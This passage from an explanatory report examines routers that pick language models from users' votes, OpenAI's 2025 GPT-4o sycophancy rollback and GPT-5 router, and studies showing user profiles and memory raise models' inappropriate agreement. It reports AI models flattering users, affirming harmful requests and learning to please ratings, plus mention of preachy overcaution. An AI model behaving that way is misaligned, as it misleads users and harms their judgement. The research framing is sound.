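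Once a personal router is running, it influences the votes it learns from. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a live router gets feedback only on the model it calls, while most routers learn from datasets in which every model has answered every prompt. Researchers call this limited feedback "bandit feedback", after the gambler who learns about a slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", only by playing it.

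Suppose a warm model would satisfy Ana 70% of the time and a blunt one 80%. The router tries each model once, then always uses the one with the better average rating so far. There is a 14% chance (0.7 × 0.2) that she likes the warm model's first answer and dislikes the blunt model's. The blunt model's average is then zero, and the warm model's will always be higher because it includes one good rating, so the router never uses the blunt model again. Its records will show that Ana is satisfied 70% of the time, but not that the blunt model would satisfy her more often.

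The same problem affects the logs that operators use to train new routers. *Which LLM for Which Work?*, by Khosravi and Huo (2026), notes that a cheap model can look good merely because an earlier system sent it the easy requests. The responses other models would have given to those requests "remain unobserved", according to *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026).

Tsiourvas and colleagues measured how much this bias can lower a router's score. They started from a benchmark in which 13 models had answered every prompt and kept only one model's result for each, choosing accurate models more often. When cost didn't count, a router that ignored the bias scored 66.9, while routers that corrected for it scored between 83.3 and 85.0. A router with access to all the results scored 86.0. Several of the corrected routers gave extra weight to rare choices. If a model was chosen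 for one in ten prompts of a certain kind, each of its results on those prompts counted about ten times. This method can't correct for a model that was never chosen for such prompts, because the log contains no results to weight.

### Random exploration

The standard remedy is to make the router try models other than the one it currently rates highest. In the simplest version, it picks a model at random for a small fixed share of questions, such as 10%. Thompson sampling is more selective. For each model, the router draws a random approval rate from the range consistent with the votes so far, then picks the model with the highest draw. A model with few votes has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw. An operator can also require a minimum number of trials for each model.

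Bao and colleagues, whose company sells a router, compared such methods with ten models. The scores combine accuracy and cost on RouterArena's questions.

| Method | Score | Models used |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same model (DeepSeek-chat) | 70.3 | 1 |
| Bonus for uncertain models | 69.8 | 10 |
| Thompson sampling | 70.0 | about 2 |
| The same bonus, plus some random choices | 70.7 | 10 |
| The same bonus, after a minimum number of trials | 70.7 | 10 |
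| Ratings of every model on every prompt | 73.5 | 10 |

Thompson sampling is designed to explore, but it used only about two models. Adding random choices and minimum trials helped by less than one point. A router given every model's result would apparently do better, though its score of 73.5 is inflated because Bao and colleagues fitted it to the test questions.

Some routers explore only in training. Zeng and colleagues reward their router for varying its choices, so that it doesn't settle too early on one model, such as the largest. The bandit-feedback router by Wei, Yang and colleagues also makes random choices in training, but in use it always picks the model it rates highest. A router that always does this will not detect by itself that Ana's taste has changed.

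Exploring models for one person is slow. If a router chooses at random for 10% of Ana's questions, and she votes as often as the average Arena user, it gets one vote on a random choice about every 85 conversations. Getting one such vote for each of ten models would take about 850 conversations. Theory also suggests that a router needs more questions to learn when it gets feedback only on the model it chose. In *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026), this partial feedback raises the guaranteed limit on the router's losses by a factor of the square root of the number of models. With ten models, the router needs feedback on ten times as many questions to get the same guarantee. This is another reason for a personal router to use other people's votes too.

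Showing a user two answers and asking which is better, as Arena does, gives the router information about two models at once. *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (2025) describes a router that learns this way while in use. This method requires the operator to pay for both answers and the user to read them.

None of these methods changes what people vote for. Khosravi and Huo point out that, for automatic scores and user feedback in general, random trials remove the bias in who gets which model but not the bias in the score itself. On a log from a live service that recorded both a score and the outcome it stood for, their method of adding random trials reduced the loss from poor choices only from 0.00176 to 0.00157.

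Exploration can speed up the narrowing of choice. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated a user whose interest in an item grew with every click and shrank when the user ignored it. Purely random recommendations narrowed the user's interests most slowly, but a little randomness could speed up the narrowing because it helped the system find the items the user would become most attached to. A steady supply of new items slowed the narrowing, and frequent releases of new AI models might do the same for a router.

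In the example of P and Q, Ana's early votes might happen to favour P, the better model. A router that never explored would then keep sending her to P. Exploration would correct the router's mistaken estimate of which model she prefers and move her to Q.

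## ChatGPT as a test case

In 2025, OpenAI tried out parts of vote-based routing on hundreds of millions of people. In April it released a version of ChatGPT's main model trained partly on users' approval, and in August it introduced a router that chose between models for them. OpenAI did not say that it chose models by each person's own votes, so neither change tested vote-based routing directly.

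### An update that flattered everybody

GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in May 2024, was ChatGPT's default model. An update to it began reaching users on April 24, 2025, and had reached all of them by the next day. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI described the changes to how the model responded as subtle.

Users noticed the changes in ChatGPT at once. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. A model like this might well have told Ana to resign the same day.

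By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

When OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning, it scores their answers with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The weight given to each signal shapes the finished model. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, which OpenAI considers useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes and the new signal together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

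Changes that look harmless one at a time can together have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the comparison by 0.4 towards flattery. With one change the honest answer still leads by 0.6, and with two by 0.2. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and training starts to favour it.

OpenAI called its account an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the ratings, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause. Han and colleagues' experiment at Meta makes this explanation more plausible, since training a chatbot on users' heart reactions also made it less helpful.

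### Why the tests did not stop it

The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests, including tests of behaviour. It had also done well in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new model and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. But some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the test results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

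None of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discourages it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, which doesn't include sycophancy.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the model's sycophancy because it relied on thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers and how much people used the model. If people give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, a model trained on those ratings will learn to agree, and it will then do well in a test that counts them. Frick and colleagues' routers raised the same problem, but the researchers could also test the routers on questions with known answers. OpenAI's release process had no equivalent check for sycophancy.

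People may also like each flattering answer but come to dislike the model that keeps producing them. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 29), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A vote-based router would have the same weakness, because users vote on single answers or pairs of answers rather than on a month of advice.

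The April failure happened without personal routing. OpenAI had optimised one model for the approval of its whole user base, and all users got that same model. Stored memories about individual users may have worsened the sycophancy. OpenAI had seen this in some cases but had no evidence that it happened broadly.

Giving everyone the same model probably helped expose the fault, because people who dislike flattery received it too and complained within days. If a personal router had sent the flattering model only to people who had rewarded flattery, fewer people would have complained, and the average ratings might even have been higher than in April.

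### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, including problems with a model's personality or reliability, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even minor updates.

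OpenAI said it would revise how it collected and used feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings. It also promised users more control, because no single default personality could suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. Part of the remedy for sycophancy was more personal choice, though mostly through settings that people adjust deliberately. Selecting a blunt style shows a user's preference more clearly than a router could infer it from a few dozen votes.

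In August 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reported that GPT-5 had reduced sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. OpenAI had added training examples that would normally lead a model to agree too much, and taught the model not to. It also acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can sometimes reduce user satisfaction. When that happens, a system that maximised satisfaction alone would treat the reduction in sycophancy as a mistake.

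### The router in GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, as a quick model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones and a router that chose between them. The choice depended on the type and difficulty of the conversation, whether the task needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". After a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of both models answered instead.

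OpenAI said it continuously trained the router on signals including when users switched models, how often they preferred particular responses, and measured correctness. The first two come from users' behaviour, and the third is a shared standard. OpenAI did not say how much weight it gave each signal. On questions like Ana's about leaving her job, the router may have had to learn mainly from users' reactions.

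ChatGPT's router was closer to prompt-based than vote-based routing. OpenAI described learning from users in general and didn't mention a separate record of each person's preferences. The router also chose mainly between speed and depth, so it had fewer opportunities to increase flattery than a router choosing among models from many companies.

The launch still went badly. Fortune (2025) reported that developers complained of degraded performance and that many people blamed the router. Many users had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model, but it was a collection of models that differed in strength and cost. A user who gets a poor answer from such a system can't easily tell whether the router chose the wrong model by mistake or chose a cheaper one to save the company money.

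OpenAI soon let people choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, expected most users to want Auto, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. But OpenAI withdrew automatic switching in stages over the next year, as its *ChatGPT release notes* show.

| Date | Users affected | Change |
|---|---|---|
| December 11, 2025 | Free, and Go (a cheap subscription) | The quick model answers unless the user selects Thinking |
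| March 17, 2026 | Paying users with the new model menu | Auto becomes an optional setting called "Auto-switch to Thinking" |
| September 14, 2026 | Plus and Pro subscribers | OpenAI retires automatic switching from Instant to Thinking |

OpenAI said it made the December change "to maximize choice". The change may also have saved money, since reasoning models usually need more computation for each answer. Neither explanation implies that the router chose models badly, and OpenAI did not publish figures on how often it chose well.

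Some of the router's work had meanwhile moved into the models. From November 2025, GPT-5.1 Instant could itself reason a little longer about a hard question. In 2026, OpenAI also gave its Instant and Thinking modes a more similar tone, so that asking for more thought would no longer feel like switching to another model. As the models become more alike in manner, it matters less to someone like Ben which one answers.

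By late 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers chose ChatGPT's thinking level themselves. Free users got one model by default and could select Think for harder questions. The October version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* said that on Plus and Pro, even asking ChatGPT to "think harder" would not change the thinking level. According to a later version, which covers GPT-6.2, OpenAI still offers business customers a setting that adds thinking automatically. ChatGPT can also switch models when someone reaches a usage limit.

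### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI introduced the router, it also replaced GPT-4o and several other models with GPT-5, and for some users losing the older models mattered more. Those models disappeared from a person's account as soon as GPT-5 arrived there, and old conversations reopened in GPT-5 (Willison, 2025).

On August 8, the day after the launch, Altman promised on Reddit to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By August 12 it was available again to all paying users, though free users did not get it back. Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement.

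OpenAI (2026) later said that some Plus and Pro users had needed more time to switch models for work such as developing creative ideas, and that they had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. OpenAI had already withdrawn the flattering April version, so these users weren't asking for that one.

GPT-5 was the better model by OpenAI's measurements. With web search on, its responses were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. But a lower error rate matters little to someone writing a story, and a warm manner is not in itself a fault. Someone who has spent months learning to work with one model also loses something when it suddenly becomes unavailable, even if its replacement scores higher on every test.

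OpenAI accepted part of this argument. It used the feedback to change the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and in December 2025 it let users ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, headers and lists. With these settings, Ana can ask for a kinder tone without also asking for approval of her plans.

Users' requests for GPT-4o's return don't show that it gave good advice. A person might ask for it back because they valued its help with writing or being told they were right, and a vote-based router would have kept sending them to GPT-4o in either case. To judge whether that was good for them, someone would have had to examine the answers they received, and OpenAI offered no such evidence about the users who had asked for the model's return.

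On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. It said that it had made the improvements users had asked for and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share is weak evidence of how strongly those users felt, and free users could not choose the model. It could also represent many people, since 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users in April 2025 would be 500,000.

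Some users campaigned against the retirement under the hashtag #keep4o. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* linked the campaign to worries about accessibility. OpenAI retired the model anyway. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could use GPT-4o in customised versions of ChatGPT until April 3, after which no ChatGPT plan included it. Developers could still use it in their own software at that time.

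Later changes were less abrupt. In May 2026, OpenAI gave 30 days' notice before retiring GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice before retiring o3. When OpenAI added GPT-6 to ChatGPT in October, people who had specifically selected GPT-5.6 Sol kept it.

### Sensitive conversations

Users who selected GPT-4o from the menu could still get answers from another model. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that could switch models when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics. After strong reactions from GPT-4o users, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the system in a statement that Willison reproduced on September 28. The system worked message by message and switched only temporarily, to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked.

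On October 3, OpenAI changed ChatGPT to send messages showing signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected Auto or a model without reasoning, such as GPT-4o. OpenAI had updated GPT-5 Instant, with guidance from mental health experts, to recognise distress and point people to crisis services. It reported that this quick model now performed as well on such conversations as GPT-5's reasoning model.

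OpenAI had good reasons to intervene. Its April update had reinforced negative emotions, and a person in acute distress may be a poor judge of which answer will help. Their thumbs-up for an answer that deepens their despair is a bad reason to keep using the model that wrote it.

The users who objected also had a good case. They had chosen a model and paid for access to it, and another one could take over in the middle of a painful conversation. Someone writing about a parent's death may be sad without being in crisis, and may want the familiar model to keep replying. In its October note, OpenAI compared GPT-5 Instant with GPT-5's reasoning model but compared neither with GPT-4o, so these users had little evidence that the switch would help them. OpenAI acknowledged in January 2026 that it still had to deal with overly cautious or preachy responses.

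Telling people about a switch only when they ask also means they have to suspect one first. OpenAI could have protected people in distress and still displayed a notice whenever it switched models. A notice would not have satisfied those who wanted GPT-4o in every conversation, but it would have let them see when the company had overruled their choice.

When OpenAI stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro subscribers to Thinking in September 2026, it kept the ability to switch models for safety. This was also stated on the October help page. The later version omits the statement, but OpenAI's release notes up to October 30 record no end to the practice. By then, those subscribers could again choose how long ChatGPT should think about a hard question, although OpenAI could still decide which model answered them in a sensitive conversation.

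## Do models agree more when they know the user?

When OpenAI explained the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flattering, it had no evidence that stored memories generally made the model more sycophantic. Researchers have since tested dozens of models for this effect by asking the same question with and without information about the user and comparing the answers.

All of these experiments test a single model that receives information about a user, not a router choosing between models. No published study appears to have measured sycophancy in a vote-based router. Dai and colleagues tested how often their router picked the model a user preferred, as did *GMTRouter*, but neither study tested how often that model agreed with a user who was wrong. *MARS* (2026) describes a router that learns from a language model's scores. The paper proposes using people's own ratings instead but does not test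 the idea.

### A profile placed before the question

For the largest of these experiments, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages meant to get a model to agree when it shouldn't, each tailored to one of 953 fictional users. The messages make claims about facts, morals, the users themselves, their work or the nature of AI. Some users seem more open to correction than others.

Fourteen models answered the messages under 13 conditions. In the baseline condition, each model received only the message. In the main test, it first received a one-paragraph profile of the person the message was written for. For someone like Ana, the profile might mention her office job and that she likes encouragement, and the message might claim that a café can't fail if its owner loves it enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the 14 models, graded every answer for inappropriate agreement. The team found no clear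 sign that it was lenient with its own answers.

A matching profile raised the inappropriate agreement rate by 6.97 percentage points on average, from about 22% to 29%. The rate rose for all 14 models, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

Extra text of any kind might have changed the answers, so the team also tried another person's profile and a long conversation about mathematics, science and coding. Each long conversation in this table has about 32,000 tokens.

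| What the model received before the message | Change from baseline (points) |
|---|---|
| Matching profile | +7.0 |
| Profile of a very different person | +0.3 |
| Long technical conversation | −1.5 |
| Long conversation with the same person | +1.7 |
| Long conversation with a very different person | +2.2 |
| Matching profile, then long technical conversation | +2.4 |
| Matching profile, then long conversation with the same person | +3.5 |

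The wrong profile had no clear effect, and the technical conversation slightly lowered the rate. The increase therefore depended on what the profile said about the user, and extra length alone can't explain it.

The profile mattered less when a long conversation came between it and the message. It added 3.9 points to the rate after a technical conversation and only 1.8 after a conversation with the same person. Models may give less weight to a profile that is far from the question, or a personal conversation may already contain much of the same information. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

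Conversations with the wrong person also increased agreement, slightly more than conversations with the right one did. The models may have been responding to the personal tone of the earlier messages as well as to facts about the user. Conversations in which only about 10% of the text was personal had a similar effect.

The way a user wrote a single message was associated with a larger difference in inappropriate agreement than the profile was. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to correction and 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it. People who write defensively may therefore get more agreement even from a service that stores nothing about them.

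The 7-point average comes from conditions that made an effect more likely, because the team wrote each message for the person in the profile. In ordinary use, much of what a service knows about Ana will have nothing to do with her question, and the result for the wrong profile suggests that such information has little effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test rather than an estimate of how often the problem occurs. They also turned off the models' reasoning modes, which might have changed the results in either direction.

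### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real people's chat histories. They recruited 38 students in the United States to use a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini for their usual requests. Over two weeks, the students sent an average of 90 messages each.

The team then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, with these histories added. The requests came from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on who was in the wrong. In all ten cases, voters had blamed the person asking. The team rewrote the posts so that any of the students could plausibly have sent them. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

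Each model answered with no history, with a student's full conversation, and with a memory profile that a language model had extracted from that conversation.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without history | Change with full conversation (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
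| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |

GPT-5.1 showed no significant rise in sycophancy with either a memory profile or full conversations. Llama 4 Scout showed no significant rise with a memory profile but became much more sycophantic with full conversations. The full-conversation result for Llama 4 Scout is shaky because the team had to exclude 38% of the students' conversations, which the model had answered with nonsense.

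Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate without a history and the largest increase with a profile. Adding the two figures gives roughly 75%, far above GPT-5.1's rate. A ranking of models tested without information about the user can therefore be quite wrong when the models have that information.

Part of the increase had nothing to do with the students. When Jain and colleagues replaced the students' conversations with unrelated synthetic ones of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini. For GPT-4.1 Mini, a student's own conversation had no more effect than a synthetic one. The students' ratings of how well two of the models could describe their personalities had no significant relationship with sycophancy.

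The memory profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. If so, a service could reduce the problem by changing a few sentences in its prompt while keeping all its information about Ana.

In a second experiment, on politics, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how closely the explanations reflected their own views. Giving the models a student's conversation made no significant difference on average. But when a model could describe a student's politics very accurately, its explanations scored a quarter to half a point closer to that student's views, on a four-point scale, than when it could not guess the student's politics at all. An explanation can lean towards a student's politics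 without containing anything false, so this differs from telling someone at fault that they did nothing wrong.

### What a memory leaves out

A short profile can have more effect than the whole conversation it came from. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues at Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, offer an explanation in *Recalling Too Well* (2026). They tested three commercial memory systems, which extract short notes from a conversation and add them to later prompts.

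In the team's simulated conversations, a user expresses a mistaken view to an assistant. The team later asked a model a question about the same topic. Using only questions the model had answered correctly without any conversation history, they measured how often it switched to the user's wrong answer.

On moral questions with widely accepted answers, GPT-5.2 switched its answer 5.7% of the time when it could read the full conversation. When it had notes from one of the three memory systems, the rate was 18.1%, 34.3% or 41.2%, depending on the system. On questions about science and medicine, the rate stayed below 4% with every system.

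Bensal and colleagues blame the notes for recording the user's opinion without the context that corrected it. Suppose Ana once insisted that her partner had no right to ask about their savings, and the assistant explained why he did. A note might say only that Ana considers her savings private, so the next model to read it would not know about the assistant's objection.

Further tests fit this explanation. With Mem0, the system that had the largest effect on GPT-5.2, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported or criticised the user's mistaken view, but it fell from 42.1% to 6.9% if the user had then admitted the mistake. Notes about users who were right corrected 72% to 87% of the models' wrong answers on the moral questions. These systems therefore pull a model towards the view the user last expressed, whether or not it is true.

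*OP-Bench*, a test of how models misuse memories, had similar results with different models. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) found that adding memory lowered models' scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. Only 400 of the test's 1,700 items concern sycophancy, so those figures don't measure it alone. The rest check whether a model brings up irrelevant personal details or keeps repeating itself. On the 100 items in which a user gets a fact wrong, GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting the error fell from 81 out of 100 to between 38 and 44, depending on the memory system.

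Personal information can make answers less accurate even when the user has expressed no opinion. In *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) took questions with known answers and added user preferences, such as a liking for concise answers. Of the questions each model had answered correctly without them, GPT-4.1 got 5% wrong and Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, got 26% wrong. A request for brevity, for example, can cut short the reasoning that a hard question needs. The net loss of accuracy is smaller, because these figures leave out questions that a model got right only with a preference added.

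Okite and colleagues reduced the problem by having one model answer the question without seeing the preference and a second model adapt the answer to that preference. Errors, including failures to follow the preference, fell by about a quarter on average. For Ana, a service could first work out the risks of opening a café, then decide how gently to explain them.

### Advisers and debating partners

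Knowing the user can also make a model more willing to disagree. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models profiles of fictional people, with details such as age, job and personality. Another language model compared each model's answers in pairs, one written with a profile and one without, and decided which showed more of a given quality. A result of 50% means the profile made no difference.

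| Task | Quality compared | Answer with the profile showed more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | Emotional validation | 65.8% |
| Personal advice | Acceptance of the user's framing | 26.8% |
| Judging a conflict | Emotional validation | 63.8% |
| Judging a conflict | Acceptance of the user's framing | 50.9% |
| Debate | Openness to the user's position | 70.4% |

When giving personal advice, the models became warmer but also more likely to question the user's description of the problem. For example, if Ana asks how to persuade her partner that the café is a good idea, a model might suggest that her partner may have a point instead of offering persuasive arguments.

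Kelley and Riedl interpret this as greater independence. They think an adviser can use a profile to diagnose the problem differently. That diagnosis could still be wrong. For example, a model told that Ana is anxious might attribute a dispute about money to her anxiety, and this would count as questioning her framing. Their comparison measured whether an answer challenged the user but did not establish whether the challenge was sound.

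In debates, the model first argued for one side of a public question, such as whether biofuels are sustainable, and the user then agreed or disagreed strongly. When the model had a profile of the user, it was usually more open to the user's position. In tests with one model, Qwen3 235B, a few demographic details had nearly as much effect as a full profile, while neutral text unrelated to the user had none. Openness is not always a fault in a debate, but the user had given only an opinion and some facts about themselves, with no new argument.

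The team also had Qwen3 235B defend a position through ten rounds of objections. The model gave up its position more often as the debate went on. Giving it a profile of its opponent did not significantly change how often it gave in, but it gave in significantly more often when the objections drew on the opponent's supposed personal experience. The same happened when the model was supposed to defend a user's long-term goal against a more immediate wish. If Ana were saving for her café, a model might hold out against a general argument for an expensive holiday but give in once she described how exhausted she was.

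On factual questions, profiles did not systematically increase sycophancy. Models gave up correct answers because users challenged them, whoever those users were.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from how they define sycophancy. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 models for resistance to sycophancy, where 100 is best. With a user profile, GPT-5.4's score fell from 76.2 to 10.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 49.0 to 1.2. Yet in the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Claude models scored close to the minimum for inappropriate agreement.

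Both results can be right. Wang, Wu and colleagues lower a model's score when its answer moves away from its general answer and towards the user's preferences. If Ana likes quiet places and a model recommends a quiet street for her café, its answer has moved towards her preferences but need not endorse anything false. An operator who wants to avoid sycophantic models could therefore choose quite different ones depending on the test. Klem and Peters (2026) point to an extreme case in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, where two benchmarks rank the same group of models and Gemini is the most sycophantic on one and the least on the other. One benchmark mainly counts explicit agreement with users' factual claims, and the other also counts softened criticism and emotional validation.

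Real users may also differ from fictional ones. A fictional profile is short and consistent, and researchers often write it to suit the question, whereas real histories contain a lot of irrelevant material. In Jain and colleagues' study, the students' conversations included coursework, recipes and car repairs. These conversations increased sycophancy much less than the short profiles did for three of the five models.

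Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, had 800 people put the same questions to ChatGPT or Gemini through their own accounts. They compared the answers with those the same models gave without any personal information, but did not measure sycophancy. When asked to recommend companies, the models suggested Tesla 93% of the time without personal information and 35% of the time for real users. Recommendations tended to vary more across fictional profiles than across real accounts, but answers to two medical questions varied more across real accounts. Tests with fictional users can therefore overstate or understate how much answers vary between real users.

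The model's role explains some of the differences, as the contrast between advice and debate shows, but not all. Two studies used conflicts from the same Reddit forum and got different results. Profiles made three of five models more likely to clear the user of blame in Jain and colleagues' study, while they had no consistent effect on how nine models assigned blame in Kelley and Riedl's. The two teams tested different models. Jain and colleagues also told the models to personalise their answers and limited them to 75 words, which leaves little room to both comfort and criticise Ana.

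The way people reach a model can also affect how sycophantic it is. Klem and Peters sent the same prompts to four models through their public chat services and through their APIs, the connections that software developers use. The chat services were generally more sycophantic, but DeepSeek's model was an exception on one measure. When given each side of the same conflict in turn, it cleared both parties of blame in 43% of cases through the chat service and 82.3% through the API. Most studies of sycophancy use APIs, as would a router that draws on several companies' models, so the studies' results may apply better to such a router than to what people see in ChatGPT.

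### From one model to a choice of models

A router that relies only on votes gives the chosen model no information about the user, so the 7-point increase from profiles doesn't apply to it. The relevant measure is how much the models differ when they know nothing about her.

Without a user profile, the 14 models in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study had inappropriate agreement rates ranging from 0.18% to 47.88% on the same messages. That gap is nearly seven times the average increase from adding a profile, so the choice of model can matter more than whether the model knows the user.

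The gap will be smaller in many real pools. The 14 models include small or old ones such as GPT-4o Mini, and all are older than the Gemini 4 models that led Arena in November 2026. Without a history, the three strongest models in Jain and colleagues' study gave sycophantic answers 30% to 41% of the time, while the range across all five models was 30% to 73%. If an operator offers only leading models, a router may not be able to increase sycophancy much.

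Whether votes would push a router towards the most agreeable models is a separate question. Feng and colleagues explain that a high score from a personal router means the user will probably prefer that model, not that it does best by a measure common to all users.

The Arena votes described earlier allow a rough estimate of how much inappropriate agreement helps a model win votes. When only one of two answers agreed inappropriately, that answer won about 55% of the time. Suppose the models with the highest and lowest rates of inappropriate agreement were equally good in every other way. On messages like those in the experiment, their answers would differ in this way a little under half the time. If voters chose at random in the remaining cases, the more agreeable model would win about 52.5% of all votes. Even a modest difference in quality could outweigh that advantage, so the average voter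 might not push a router towards agreement.

If Ana chose the inappropriately agreeing answer 80% of the time, the more agreeable model would win about 64% of her votes. If Ben chose it only 20% of the time, that model would win about 36% of his. With enough votes from each of them, a router could then send Ana to a model that agrees with almost half of her mistaken claims, and Ben to one that agrees with almost none of his.

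A service that combines routing with profiles could add one effect to the other. It would also be harder to test, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least sycophantic of five models without a history, but its sycophancy increased the most with a profile. An operator who screened models using anonymous questions might choose Gemini for Ana as the safest, then lose that advantage by supplying her profile. To avoid this, the operator would have to test each model with the kind of profile it will receive in use.

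## Effects on what users believe

A router that learned from Ana's votes might send her to a model that agrees with almost half of her mistaken claims. She might discount the extra agreement, or she might have made up her mind already. The router strengthens her mistaken beliefs only if agreement changes her judgement and she keeps voting for the model that gives it. Researchers have tested both conditions, but with single models, usually instructed to agree or disagree, and not with routers.

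### Quarrels and apologies

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole" in which voters had blamed the person asking but GPT-4o had cleared them. Each participant read either an answer that took their side or one that agreed with the voters. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds.

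Participants then gave ratings on seven-point scales. The table shows how many points higher or lower the ratings were when the AI took the participant's side.

| Experiment | Participants | "I was in the right" | Willing to make amends | Quality of the answer | Would use it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, supposed source varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
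| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

The team also read messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. After a disapproving answer, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an agreeing one.

People therefore gave higher ratings to the answers that left them less willing to apologise. Each participant saw only one kind of answer, so nobody compared the two, but the live chat's margin of error allows a rough estimate of how often the agreeing chatbot would be preferred. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of the agreeing chatbot would be higher than a random rating of the disapproving one about 59% of the time. The more agreeable answer won about as often in Arena when ties are left out. With a 59% preference, a router that always picks the model more likely to win would pick the agreeing one every time.

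Agreement was the harmful option only if the participant was at fault. Reddit voters had judged this for the imagined conflicts, but nobody had judged it for the live chats. According to the team's 2025 preprint of the same name, the disapproving chatbot in those chats had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so it may have talked some blameless people into apologising. The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people often took neutral answers as agreement, so the 1.03-point gap could mean that agreement made people surer of themselves, that disapproval made them less sure, or both.

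The first experiment also varied the tone, and friendlier, more casual wording did not change the effect on people's judgement, so Ana's taste for warm language need not harm her. In the second experiment, the team told some participants that the answer came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its answer influenced them just as much.

### Why agreement persuades

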